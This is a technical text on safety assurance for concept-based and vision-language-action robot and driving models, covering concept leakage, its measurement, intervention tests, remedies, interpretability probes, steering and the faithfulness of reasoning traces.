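A developer who claims that the delivery robot stops because its predictor detected a person must rule out other causes of the stop. Testing the concept's accuracy can't do this, because the decision head may also use information hidden in the concept values or sent through a connection that bypasses them. A log of the four concepts would then omit some of the information behind the command. Ward and Habli's premise about the order of computation doesn't exclude information hidden in the concept values, because the head would still compute its command from the concept layer.

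### How a concept value can carry more than its name

A yes/no value for "person in path" carries at most one bit of information. It carries less if one answer is rare, for example 0.47 bits if someone is in the path in 10% of frames. A score from 0.00 to 1.00 with two decimals has 101 possible values and can carry up to log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits. Four such scores allow about 104 million combinations, compared with sixteen for four yes/no values.

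Suppose the developer now wants the robot to stop for a person within two metres and only slow down for one further away, but has not included distance as a concept. Joint training penalises wrong commands, so it favours any network that passes information about distance to the head, whatever the route. The predictor might learn to output 0.95 for a near person and 0.70 for a distant one, and the head might learn to stop above 0.85 and slow down between 0.50 and 0.85. Both scores are above the threshold of 0.5, so the concept still tests as perfectly accurate. An engineer who reads 0.70 in the log would take it for doubt about whether anybody is there, when it indicates that the person is more than two metres away.

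The code could equally be reversed, with 0.70 for near and 0.95 for distant. If the predictor then missed a child one metre ahead and an engineer corrected the score to 1.00, the head would output "slow down". Leakage often first becomes visible when a correction makes the command worse.

Extra information can reach the head by three routes:

- **Leakage about the task.** A concept value tells the head more about the right command than the true concept would, as with the hidden distance.
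- **Leakage between concepts.** A concept value tells the head about another concept. The score for "path edge near" might rise slightly whenever a person is in the path.
- **A side channel.** The head has an input that does not belong to any named concept.

Leakage between concepts can make a model more reliable. Parisini and colleagues, drawing on 2023 work by Heidemann and colleagues, describe it as a form of error correction, because it gives the model redundant pathways to the right output when individual concept predictions are poor. It is still a problem for an investigator. If the log records "person in path: no" but the robot stops because the edge score carried information about the person, the log no longer shows which half of the model worked.

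The first clear warnings date from 2021. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), Margeloiu and colleagues showed that an accurate concept predictor may rely on features unrelated to its concept. They used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence a value. Mahinpei and colleagues then showed that a head can use continuous concept values to extract information about other concepts or the task.

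*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mahinpei and colleagues also found weaker leakage with yes/no values. But limiting a value to one bit does not determine what that bit means. If the developer trains the predictor on the final command as well as on the labels, the predictor may learn to answer "person in path: yes" for a fallen branch, because stopping is correct there. Parisini and colleagues treat hard models as free of leakage by definition, but a developer can rely on this only if the model meets both of their conditions: it uses yes/no values and is trained independently.

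### Measuring the excess

In the distance example, suppose nobody is in the path in half of the frames, a person is near in a quarter, and a person is distant in a quarter. The correct command Y is "drive on", "stop" and "slow down" respectively, so its entropy H(Y), the average uncertainty about it, is 1.5 bits. The mutual information I between two quantities is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The true yes/no concept c separates "drive on" from the other two commands, so I(c; Y) = 1 bit. The score ĉ also encodes distance, so I(ĉ; Y) = 1.5 bits and half a bit has leaked.

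Parisini and colleagues turn this difference into a concepts-task leakage score for each concept:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; Y) − I(c; Y)] / H(Y))

For the robot, this is 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33. The interconcept score makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts, so it measures only how much a correlation exceeds the one between the true concepts.

A subtraction can hide leakage in a poor predictor, because the information it loses through mistakes offsets the information it adds. Makonnen and colleagues avoid this by measuring what the predicted concepts reveal about the output to somebody who already knows the true ones:

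I(Y; ĉ | c) = H(Y | c) − H(Y | ĉ, c)

The method estimates leakage by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then comparing how well each predicts the output. In tests on artificial data with 30 controlled levels of leakage per configuration, the estimates followed the true trend in nearly all configurations, but their stability depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which is based on decision trees, was the most reliable. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity. An assessor should therefore ask for repeated estimates and for a trial on a model in which the developer planted a known leak.

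Accuracy gives a simpler measure. In the robot example, someone who knows only whether a person is in the path can choose the right command in at most 75% of frames, so a model that gets 100% right must be using other information. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best that the true concepts allow. Its test on photographs of clothing used eight concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes", which cannot distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover. A classifier that received the true concepts reached 60% accuracy, while an ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 91%, a leakage of 31 points.

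The surplus is always zero when the true concepts are enough for perfect accuracy, even if the head doesn't use their meaning. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of coloured shapes whose class follows exactly from six concepts. The training differed only in the weight on the concept penalty, which was 0.1 for one model and 0.01 for the other. Both models had perfect concept and class accuracy, to three decimal places. When the team replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model trained with a weight of 0.1 stayed at 100% class accuracy. The other fell to about 33% because its head had learned to use a code hidden in the predicted scores.

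For a safety case, this is the most important result in the field, because the figures developers normally report do not distinguish the two models, while the leakage scores did. Across eight datasets, the concepts-task score correlated with the loss of accuracy under such replacements, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84. The lowest coefficient came from photographs of skin lesions, one of only two real datasets, so a low concepts-task score deserves more caution outside artificial data.

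None of these scores replaces an inspection of the connections. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reports leakage scores for four concept-based designs. One design had the lowest concepts-task score, 0.0017, because it predicts the label directly from the image and does not use its concepts until somebody corrects one. The score measures the information in the concept values, so it cannot detect a path that bypasses them.

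### Intervening on the concepts

An intervention directly tests how a concept affects the output. The engineer sets the concept's value by hand, keeps the rest of the input fixed, and checks whether the output changes as expected from the concept's meaning.

Skirzyński and colleagues built a benchmark for such tests from 7,680 drawings of fictional robots. The benchmark has no other connection to robotics. A known rule sorts the robots into two types by features such as the shape of the head or feet, so the researchers can tell whether a failure comes from the model or from the list of concepts.

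Their most useful test rounds each chosen concept score to the model's own yes/no answer, 1 or 0. In the delivery robot, the four scores for the child behind the parked van would become 1, 0, 0 and 0. The answers for the named concepts stay the same, so a decision based only on those answers should not change. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, after this rounding and after inserting the true answers, on the drawings where the team intervened.

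| Model | Source of the concepts | Model's own answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | The known rule | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Concept embedding model | The known rule | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Bottleneck built on CLIP scores | Labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Bottleneck built on CLIP scores | Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |

The standard bottleneck behaves as a safety argument requires. Replacing its concept scores with its own answers doesn't change its accuracy, and using the true answers improves it. The models in the last two rows lose accuracy even with the true answers, and most or all of that loss appears when their own answers replace the scores, before any answer is corrected. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models rely on information in the scores beyond the concepts. Developers who fit a concept layer with CLIP to save on labelling should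 expect this problem.

The concept embedding model, which passes a vector of numbers for each concept, loses 16 points when given its own answers but still gains 18 when given the true ones. A good response to corrections therefore does not rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues likewise conclude that a good response to interventions proves little, although a poor one reveals leakage.

If a robot performs worse after its concept scores are rounded, the scores may have been conveying either uncertainty or extra information such as distance. A score of 0.55 may reflect real uncertainty about a shape in the dark, and a head that slows the robot in uncertain cases is using the score as intended. The engineer can check by grouping frames by score. If about 70% of the frames with scores near 0.70 contain a person, the score is behaving as a probability. If all of them contain a distant person,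 the score is encoding distance.

Correcting only some concepts gives results that are harder to interpret, because it can make decisions worse even in a strict layer. Suppose a person pushes a large pram across the path, and the predictor reports "person in path: no" and "vehicle crossing: yes". Both answers are wrong, but the robot still stops. If an engineer corrects only the vehicle concept, the head receives four "no" values and the robot drives on. Correcting both concepts makes it stop again. The engineer should also test the full correction before attributing the error to leakage.

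### The dispute over harmless leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the field is wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Concept lists for real tasks are nearly always incomplete, which makes a model restricted to them less accurate. With 22 of the 112 concepts for bird photographs, a strict bottleneck identified 48% of the birds. A hybrid model with 500 additional unlabelled values identified 73% and predicted the concepts almost as well as the strict bottleneck did.

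In this account, leakage is benign if the unlabelled part contains everything about the output that the concepts miss (sufficiency) and the information about each concept sits in the part that an intervention changes (localisation). Espinosa Zarlenga encourages both by penalising errors that remain after all concepts have their true values. The hybrid model trained this way responded well to corrections. For each species, its five most heavily weighted inputs included on average 4.3 of the strict model's top five, compared with 2.0 without the penalty.

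*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, limits this defence. It proves that the two conditions do not make corrections safe. Even when localisation is exact and the shortfall in sufficiency is small, however small, correcting a concept can increase the expected error by an arbitrarily large amount.

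Suppose, for example, that the delivery robot's predictor misses a person, but a side channel carries a signal that means "the first concept, 'person in path', is wrong in this frame". The head has learned to reverse that concept's value when it receives this signal, so the robot correctly stops. If an engineer then corrects "person in path" to "yes", the side channel still carries the same signal, so the head reverses the correct value and the robot drives on.

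Verghese and colleagues also found that training on fully corrected concepts does not reliably prevent harm when a user corrects only a few, which is the normal case in a model with hundreds of concepts. They propose a further penalty whenever one more correction increases the error:

R(S ∪ {i}) − R(S) ≤ 0

Here R(S) is the expected error after someone corrects the concepts in S, and i is one more concept. Combining the two penalties substantially reduced harmful corrections without lowering accuracy.

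Both sides of this exchange judge a model by its accuracy and its response to corrections. Those are sensible criteria for a doctor who checks an x-ray model's concepts before accepting its answer. But nobody corrects the delivery robot's concepts while it drives, and its safety case depends on the claim that only the named concepts caused the command. That claim is false for any model that gains accuracy from leakage, however well the model responds to corrections.

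Espinosa Zarlenga also sets aside the objections that matter most here, which are that leaked signals may fail when conditions change and may encourage a model to learn shortcuts. The paper accepts these concerns but treats shortcuts as a general weakness of neural networks. An assessor can agree and still worry, because nobody will have tested whether a hidden code for distance works in fog if nobody knows the code exists. A developer who prefers the more accurate hybrid model can honestly argue that the concepts contribute to the decision, while relying on whole-system tests for the rest.

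### Concepts that always appear together

A head that uses only the concept values may still depend on the wrong feature of the environment. If the delivery robot's recordings come from a town where kerbs are usually wet, "path edge near" and "surface slippery" will nearly always have the same value. The predictor could then learn to detect only kerbs and report both concepts whenever one is present.

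Overall accuracy can hide the fact that a predictor copies one concept from another. Suppose "surface slippery" and "path edge near" agree in 98% of 10,000 test frames. A predictor that copies its answer for "surface slippery" from "path edge near" is right in 9,800 frames and wrong in all 200 where the concepts differ. The developer should report accuracy on those 200 frames separately and record more like them, showing dry kerbs or ice in the middle of the path. The traffic-sign study had no such frames because the concept labels for every photograph came from the name of the sign.

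Neither yes/no values nor a low leakage score helps with this problem. To measure leakage, Parisini and colleagues compare the correlation between predicted concepts with the correlation between the true concepts in the same data. If the true concepts agree in 98% of frames, a predictor whose predictions agree in every frame adds little to the leakage score.

Interventions on the concept layer don't help either, because they take place after the predictor has produced its output. The engineer has to change the scene, by pouring water on one part of the pavement or by editing the image so that a person appears without the parked cars that usually surround people in the recordings.

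### Remedies and their costs

Replacing scores with yes/no values is the simplest remedy, but it reduces accuracy, sometimes sharply. On the clothing photographs, two designs with yes/no concepts scored 52% and 58%, compared with 91% for the leaky model. Most of that difference is accuracy the leaky model gained from information other than the named concepts. But yes/no values also discard real uncertainty about the concepts, and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such models start with far lower accuracy and improve much more slowly when a user corrects only a few concepts.

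*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) keeps continuous values but penalises any content that the concept does not explain. Standard training requires each value to predict its concept but lets it encode other information too, so in the worst case one value could contain the entire image. The paper's method adds a small network that predicts each value from the true concept, and training reduces the difference between the predicted and actual values.

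To check the effect, the experiment measured how much the layer reduced uncertainty about selected image properties that were not among the concepts. The table gives this reduction as a share of the total uncertainty, followed by task accuracy.

| Training | Shapes3D: extra information | Shapes3D: accuracy | Birds: extra information | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 18.1% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
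| Weak penalty | 2.5% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On the artificial Shapes3D images, the concepts alone support only about 30% accuracy. The weak penalty cut the measured extra information from 18.1% to 2.5%, yet accuracy stayed at 100%, so the decisions still depended mainly on something other than the concepts. A developer who reported only the drop in extra information would give the false impression that the decisions depended mainly on the concepts. On the bird photographs, the strong penalty lowered accuracy by four points and still left some extra information.

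Adding the missing concepts removes the accuracy gain from leakage. If the delivery robot had a fifth concept, "person within two metres", the true concepts would determine all three commands, and a hidden code would not make the head more accurate. More concepts require more labelling and a longer table to check. Each yes/no concept doubles the number of rows, so five concepts give 32 and ten give 1,024. Parisini and colleagues recommend testing the list before building the model, by training several kinds of head on the true concepts. If none is accurate enough, the list is incomplete.

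That test depends on the data containing the missing case. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models on drawings with six types of foot and tested them on ten. With every listed concept corrected, the standard bottleneck was right on 92% of drawings with familiar feet and 77% of those with new ones. Three designs that pass extra image information to the head did not outperform an ordinary network. Adding such a side channel therefore does not remove the need to consider what the concept list omits.

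A developer can also constrain the head so that each output depends only on the concepts that should affect it. Kalampalikis and colleagues did this for the clothing photographs by removing all other connections. Accuracy fell to 57%, below the 60% ceiling, even though the concept values were still continuous. Training took 1 to 2.5 times as long as for a standard bottleneck.

Constraints can be wrong, however. Skirzyński and colleagues constrained a model so that having knees could never count as evidence against one type of fictional robot. A practitioner might reasonably assume this, but it contradicted the true rule. Before corrections, the constrained model was more accurate than the unconstrained one, because its predictor could not recognise knees anyway. Correcting every concept then improved its accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight for the unconstrained model.

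For a robot, a one-way side channel may be the best compromise. The developer could let unlabelled image features make the robot stop or slow down, but never cancel a stop that "person in path" has triggered. All eight "yes" rows of the delivery robot's table would still lead to "stop", so goal G3 would still hold. The robot could also stop for an open manhole that no concept covers. However, the developer could no longer claim that every stop has a named reason, and the robot might make more unnecessary stops.

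### Bypass paths in driving systems

Self-driving systems trained end to end are usually designed so that information can reach the planner without passing through the named concepts. UniAD's planner, for example, works from learned vectors, so deleting a decoded box cannot change the plan. An assessor can therefore reject the claim "the car braked because of this box" from the architecture alone.

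Waymo's 2025 description of its driverless taxis gives a more complicated case. Three paths matter:

1. Sensor data become learned embeddings, which feed into the planned trajectory.
2. Sensor data become readable outputs, which may also inform the trajectory.
3. The readable outputs help to validate the trajectory before the car follows it.

The embeddings correspond to the hybrid model's unlabelled values, and Dolgov's reason for keeping them is much like Espinosa Zarlenga's. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 has a comparable path alongside its written explanation.

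An engineer with access to such a system could test how much the planner relies on the readable objects by replaying, say, 500 scenes in which the car gave way to a pedestrian. Suppose that deleting the pedestrian from the readable objects, with the embeddings unchanged, alters the planned trajectory in 20 scenes, while erasing the pedestrian from the sensor data alters it in 480. The planner then responds to pedestrians, but in at least 460 scenes it did not need the readable object to do so. This result should be interpreted with caution, because the planner was never trained on scenes where a pedestrian appears in the embeddings but not among the readable objects.

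Kalampalikis and colleagues offer a single figure for this kind of reliance, called concept channel importance:

CCI = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_s)

The two terms measure how much the concepts (φ_c) and the side channel (φ_s) contribute to predictive performance across a dataset. The researchers increase the concepts' share by randomly switching off the whole side channel during training, and they consider a share above 0.5 sufficient for their purposes. That threshold is too low to support a claim about causes, because at 0.6 the side channel still supplies 40% of the performance. The share is also an average, so a planner could score 0.95 on ordinary roads and still depend entirely on the embeddings when it encounters a pedestrian at night.

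The validation path may support a safety argument better. If the check reads only the objects and the map, it is a strict bottleneck for one decision, whether to reject a trajectory. The developer can then claim that the car will not follow a trajectory that passes too close to a detected object, whatever the planner based it on. To test this, the engineer must record the proposed trajectory and the check's result separately, because the car's final movement depends on both.

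### A test procedure

The tests work best in a fixed order, because each one assumes that the previous one succeeded.

1. **Audit the paths.** List every input to the decision head from the code that runs on the robot, including memory from earlier frames, and confirm that each belongs to a named concept. If one does not, the claim that the command depends only on the concepts is false, and no later result can repair it. The developer must remove the path, restrict it to adding caution, or claim only that the concepts contribute. Evidence that the concepts are accurate remains valid.

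2. **Measure leakage.** Train a head on the true concepts to find the best achievable accuracy, then calculate the surplus and an information score for each concept, with repeated runs. A clear excess means that the logged names do not fully describe what the head received. The developer can no longer use the log to decide whether the predictor or the head failed. For a strict yes/no layer whose predictor learned only from concept labels, this step should merely confirm a score near zero.

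3. **Intervene.** Insert the model's own rounded answers, then the true answers for single concepts, for groups that often fail together, and for all concepts. With soft scores, Koh and colleagues used the 5th and 95th percentiles of each score in place of 0 and 1, which keeps the values within the range the head normally receives. If setting "person in path" to "yes" does not produce a stop, goal G3 fails for that scene. If the rounded answers change the command, the claim that the yes/no concepts determine it fails, even if the robot's driving is safe.

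4. **Break the correlations.** Test the predictor on scenes where concepts that usually occur together do not, and on scenes that change the person but not the surroundings. A predictor that follows the surroundings undermines goal G2, because its accuracy holds only where the old correlation does. The head may still be sound, in which case the developer can retrain the predictor alone and keep the evidence for G3.

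5. **Repeat across the ODD.** Run steps 2 to 4 separately for each condition in the operational design domain, such as low sun, rain and crowded pavements, and again after any retraining. A model can pass at noon and use a hidden code at dusk, when the concept itself is hard to see. If it fails in one condition, the developer has to exclude that condition from the context C1 or stop relying on the concept layer there, and must then show by other means that the robot stops for people at dusk.

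## Testing internal features and reasoning traces in large robot policies

The first step of that procedure, auditing the inputs to the decision head, fails for most large robot policies because they have no decision head that takes named concepts as input. A vision-language-action (VLA) model computes its motor commands through dozens of layers of unlabelled numbers. For readable evidence about such a model, a developer can use features that researchers find in these numbers, or the reasoning trace that some models generate before acting.

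Either source can support three claims about a concept. They need separate tests, because a policy can satisfy one and fail the next.

| Claim | Test | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept can be decoded | Train a simple classifier to read the concept from the policy's internal values, then score it on new scenes, including some where the concept appears without its usual surroundings | The classifier does no better than one that sees only the surroundings |
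| The concept influences the action | Keep the images and instruction fixed, change the concept inside the policy, and compare the effect with that of a random change of equal size | The action stays the same, or the random change has as much effect |
| Safe action depends on the concept | Remove the concept in scenes where the robot must react and count the unsafe actions; where the robot failed, restore the correct value and count the repairs | The robot acts just as safely without the concept |

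Suppose the delivery robot ran on a VLA model. In 1,000 recorded scenes with a person in the path, the robot stops in 990, and a classifier detects "person in path" in the policy's internal activations in 985. The developer then erases this pattern from the policy. The robot brakes later in 600 scenes but still stops in time in 980. The concept influences the robot's actions, but erasing it reduced the number of stops by only ten. The policy evidently has another way to react to pedestrians, which is good for their safety but makes the accuracy of the concept weak evidence that the robot will stop. If the robot had stopped in only 300 scenes after the erasure, that accuracy would matter a great deal.

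### Reading a concept with a probe

A classifier of this kind, like the one Schwalbe and Schels used to find digits on traffic signs, is called a probe. Its input is a layer's hidden state h, the list of numbers the layer passes to the next one, and it learns from scenes that researchers have labelled. A high score shows that h contains the labelled information in a simple form. The policy never uses the probe, so the score doesn't show that the policy uses the information.

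In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how far the two can differ. They tested the VLA models π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will look. In ten scenes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks, they left everything in place and changed only which object the instruction named, choosing one the robot could see and reach. They repeated the test with real robots in six scenes.

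| Setting | Policy | Went for the object requested | Went for the object in the original instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

With the original instructions, all four policies succeed on at least 98% of these simulated tasks, so the usual benchmark score doesn't reveal the problem. Probes on π0.5 and GR00T identified the newly requested object almost perfectly, but they read the hidden states of the instruction's own words, which included the object's name. Their accuracy therefore shows only that the name was still represented in the network, not that the policy connected it to an object on the table. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato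 sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the target word stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot picked up.

The policies did make some use of language. When a random sentence replaced the instruction, the success rate of π0.5 fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on the set with different objects. On LIBERO's Goal set, where one scene serves several tasks, it fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. A policy probably learns to use the words only where the scene alone does not determine the task, though Jiang and colleagues say that their internal analyses do not establish the mechanism. Whatever the mechanism, if a safety case relies on an instruction such as "keep away from the blue container", the developer should test it in scenes that suggest doing something else.

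### Following an instruction through the layers

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for the places where words affect the action. The exact way to do this, activation patching, has three steps:

1. Run the policy with the correct instruction and store the hidden state of each layer.
2. Run it again with a corrupted instruction, for example with "left" changed to "right".
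3. Repeat the corrupted run, but insert the stored hidden state at one layer.

effect of layer ℓ = error with layer ℓ restored − error of the corrupted run

If restoring a layer removes much of the error, that layer carries information from the instruction that matters for the action. Each activation patching measurement requires another run of the model, so Wulff and Cangelosi mainly used attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients with less computation. They then checked the layers it singled out with activation patching. They tested the action-generating parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 using 10,000 steps sampled from LIBERO demonstrations. They corrupted the instructions in five ways: substituting synonyms, using more general words such as "fruit" for "apple", reversing directions, naming objects absent from the scene, and removing all text.

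Both models responded strongly to missing text and especially to reversed directions. They responded comparatively little to rephrasing, which is desirable. They also responded comparatively little to instructions that named absent objects, which is a problem because a robot should detect an impossible request. The study measured every error against the original demonstration, so it shows which changes in wording affect the action but not whether the model interprets the words correctly.

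Attribution patching estimates the results of activation patching with less computation. Its estimates closely followed the exact results for GR00T but not for π0.5. A developer who relies on attribution patching should therefore check a sample of layers with activation patching.

### Steering a robot through its own concepts

Patching restores values from another run. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, set values by hand according to their apparent meaning. Part of each layer in a VLA model produces a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

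output = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · wᵢ

The input x determines the weights fᵢ, while training fixes the vectors wᵢ. Researchers can compare each vector with the model's vocabulary to find the words it matches most closely. In the vision-language model underlying π0, for example, one vector matches "mouse" and "keyboard". Häon and colleagues selected groups of vectors related to "slow", "fast", "low" and "high" and held their weights at a high value while the policy ran.

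Researchers steered OpenVLA in simulation on ten long tasks, with ten runs per task and setting. Steering the "fast" groups moved the robot's hand 27.7% further on average than steering the "slow" groups. Effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so at least one setting had practically no effect in the expected direction.

For the physical test, they fine-tuned π0-FAST, a related model, on a UR5 robot arm. The demonstrations varied in height (75 examples) or speed (120 examples), but the instructions never mentioned either. Over ten runs per condition, steering towards "low" produced the lowest paths and steering towards "slow" the slowest movements. Steering towards "high" and "fast" made little difference. Randomly chosen vectors also made little difference, which suggests that the effects of the "low" and "slow" vectors depended on their meaning.

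In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered commands while the computer calculated the steered ones. This shows that "slow" influences the commands, but not that a slowed robot still completes its task. Häon and colleagues also warn that a vector's meaning can shift between models, tasks and moments, and that one group may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". A developer who wanted to use "slow" as a safety function near people would have to rule out "slow and stuck".

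### Sparse autoencoders

A single internal value often contributes to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second network that rewrites the hidden state h as a list of features z, of which only a few are active at once, and then reconstructs the hidden state from them:

z = encode(h), ĥ = decode(z)

Training requires no labels and brings the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible while limiting the number of active features, typically to about 64. Researchers then look at what is happening whenever a feature is active and try to name it. To use such a feature as evidence, a developer must show that the reconstruction preserves what the policy needs, that the feature keeps the same meaning across scenes, and that changing it alters behaviour as the name predicts.

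Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tested the first condition by letting the robot act on the reconstruction ĥ instead of the hidden state h. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance in the hidden state, yet the success rate fell from 68% to zero. π0.5 kept a success rate of at least 95% at every layer they tried. OpenVLA chooses each action as seven numbers with 256 possible values each, so a small error can change the choice, and the errors build up as the robot moves. An assessor should ask for the robot's success rate with the reconstruction in place, because a reconstruction can explain almost all the variance and still make the robot fail.

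To find features worth testing, the team started from the robot's behaviour. An algorithm picked out key moments from the path of the robot's hand, and a second step grouped similar moments, such as approaching or releasing an object. The team ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at these events and switched off the top ones individually. To avoid damaging the rest of the hidden state, they added only the difference that the edit made:

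h′ = h + decode(z′) − decode(z)

The table gives success rates in simulation. Where the team tested four layers, it shows the range.

| Part of the policy | No edit | Event-related feature off | Random feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language part | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5, action part | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

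Features selected for one task reduced success on other tasks almost as much as on that one, so many of them probably support arm movement in general. The collapse in the last row therefore doesn't prove that the robot depends on a concept such as "grasp". To show that a robot depends on a particular concept, the developer also has to show that the robot still works in scenes where the concept should make no difference.

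Smaller edits were more informative. Amplifying one feature by half made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher during a placement task, and amplifying another made it lift the bowl 7.2 cm higher in a second task. The robot succeeded in all 50 of these trials. The first feature came from a random sample, so the ranking had missed at least one feature that affects the movement.

The real-robot study used one arm of a Mobile ALOHA robot running a fine-tuned π0.5. The team instructed it to approach either red or yellow chips and swapped the layouts so that a memorized path would fail. Suppressing selected features at layer 17 of the action part left the arm further from the requested chips. Earlier layers gave noisier results. The features therefore influence whether the robot follows the instruction, but the team could not reliably control which color it approached and did not establish what each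 feature means.

Jin and colleagues kept their edits small on the physical robot because strong edits had caused failures in simulation and could make a real arm move violently near people. They have not established safe limits for these edits. This makes it hard to test whether safe action depends on a concept, because that test requires removing the concept completely. A developer would have to run the test in simulation and then justify relying on the simulation. The method also finds only events that show in the hand's movement, so it could miss an object slipping from the gripper.

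### How a reasoning trace reaches the trajectory

A reasoning trace is already in words, so there are no features to name. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, a language part generates the explanation, and an action part then refines random noise into a trajectory. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, each layer of the action part reads the values that the matching layer of the language part stored for both the inputs and the explanation.

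*Alpamayo-R1* explains that each training trace is tied to one explicit driving decision and includes only the factors that motivated it. These traces give reasons for a recorded drive but don't record what happened inside the network. In basic training, the language part learns to reproduce the labelled text and the action part learns to reproduce the recorded trajectory. Neither objective penalises a mismatch between the model's text and its trajectory. Some developers add reinforcement learning that rewards agreement between the two, but *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) notes that most systems still use the text mainly to improve the trajectory and don't verify the text's reliability at run time.

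A reasoning trace can count as evidence of why a car acted as it did only if it describes the scene correctly, it matches the trajectory, and changing its meaning changes the trajectory. Alpamayo-R1 did poorly on the first two conditions in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (2026), which examined 300 outputs from 100 scenarios. Its traces matched the scene in 42.5% of cases, and their average consistency with the car's actions was 48.3%.

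### "Lost in Fog": a changed explanation as a warning

An unfaithful explanation might still be useful as an alarm. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested this at NVIDIA by running Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 driving clips. They made 15,968 comparisons between its output on the clean images and on eight altered versions: four strengths of random noise, darker and brighter images, and light and heavy fog. They counted an explanation as changed if even one word differed.

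| Explanation | Comparisons | Mean trajectory deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10,525 | 4.1 m | 2.2 m |
| Changed | 5,443 | 21.8 m | 15.4 m |

The mean deviation was 5.3 times larger when the explanation changed. Of the changes, 98.9% involved a different action or object, so few were harmless rewordings. In one clip, the model's original explanation was that it was keeping its distance from the car ahead. With noise in the images, its explanation was that nothing on the road needed attention.

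The distances are easy to misread. The paper defines deviation as the L2 norm of the difference between two trajectories, each with 64 points:

D = √(Σₜ ‖pₜ − p′ₜ‖²)

If every point moves by the same distance d, then D = 8d, so a deviation of 21.8 m corresponds to about 2.7 m per point, and 4.1 m to about 0.5 m. The reported deviations cannot be average distances per point, because the clean and altered trajectories both lie only about two metres from the recorded drive on average. Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat a deviation above 5 m as unsafe and describe it as enough to cross several lanes. By their definition, 5 m is about 0.6 m per point, which may or may not be dangerous.

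They then treated each changed explanation as an alarm. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that came with a deviation above 5 m, and recall is the share of deviations above 5 m that came with an alarm. The last column is the share of smaller deviations that came with an alarm.

| Alteration | Deviations above 5 m | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest noise | 18.8% | 81.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% |
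| Light fog | 18.1% | 81.9% | 76.5% | 3.7% |
| Bright | 34.7% | 79.1% | 72.8% | 10.2% |
| Dark | 51.7% | 84.2% | 63.5% | 12.8% |
| Heavy fog | 47.3% | 84.1% | 60.0% | 10.2% |
| Strongest noise | 70.6% | 84.9% | 63.3% | 27.1% |
| All eight alterations | 43.8% | 83.2% | 64.7% | 10.2% |

In total, about 7,000 comparisons had a deviation above 5 m. The alarm detected roughly 4,530 of these and missed 2,470, and it also sounded about 910 times for smaller deviations. It worked best under mild alterations. Its precision under the strongest noise was 84.9%, but an alarm that always sounded would have scored 70.6%.

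Priyadershi and Frtunikj suspect that, when the images are very poor, the language part falls back on common phrases while the action part works from the damaged image data. The model described a lane as clear with the same confidence whether the images were good or bad, so an operator who read only the current explanation would have had no warning.

None of this shows that the text determines the trajectory. The paper describes the relationship as correlational, since both outputs may depend on the same earlier values. The closest it came to a causal test was cutting the explanation to a single token. The average error against the recorded drive was then 2.33 m, compared with 2.06 m with a full explanation. Writing the text seems to help a little, but the experiment does not show whether the benefit comes from the text's meaning or only from the extra computation.

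Random numbers may also have contributed to the result. The team reset the random seed before each run. If the text and the trajectory draw on the same sequence of random numbers, an explanation of a different length would give the action part different starting noise, and the trajectory would change even if the words had no effect on it. Running the clean clips with several seeds would show how large this effect is.

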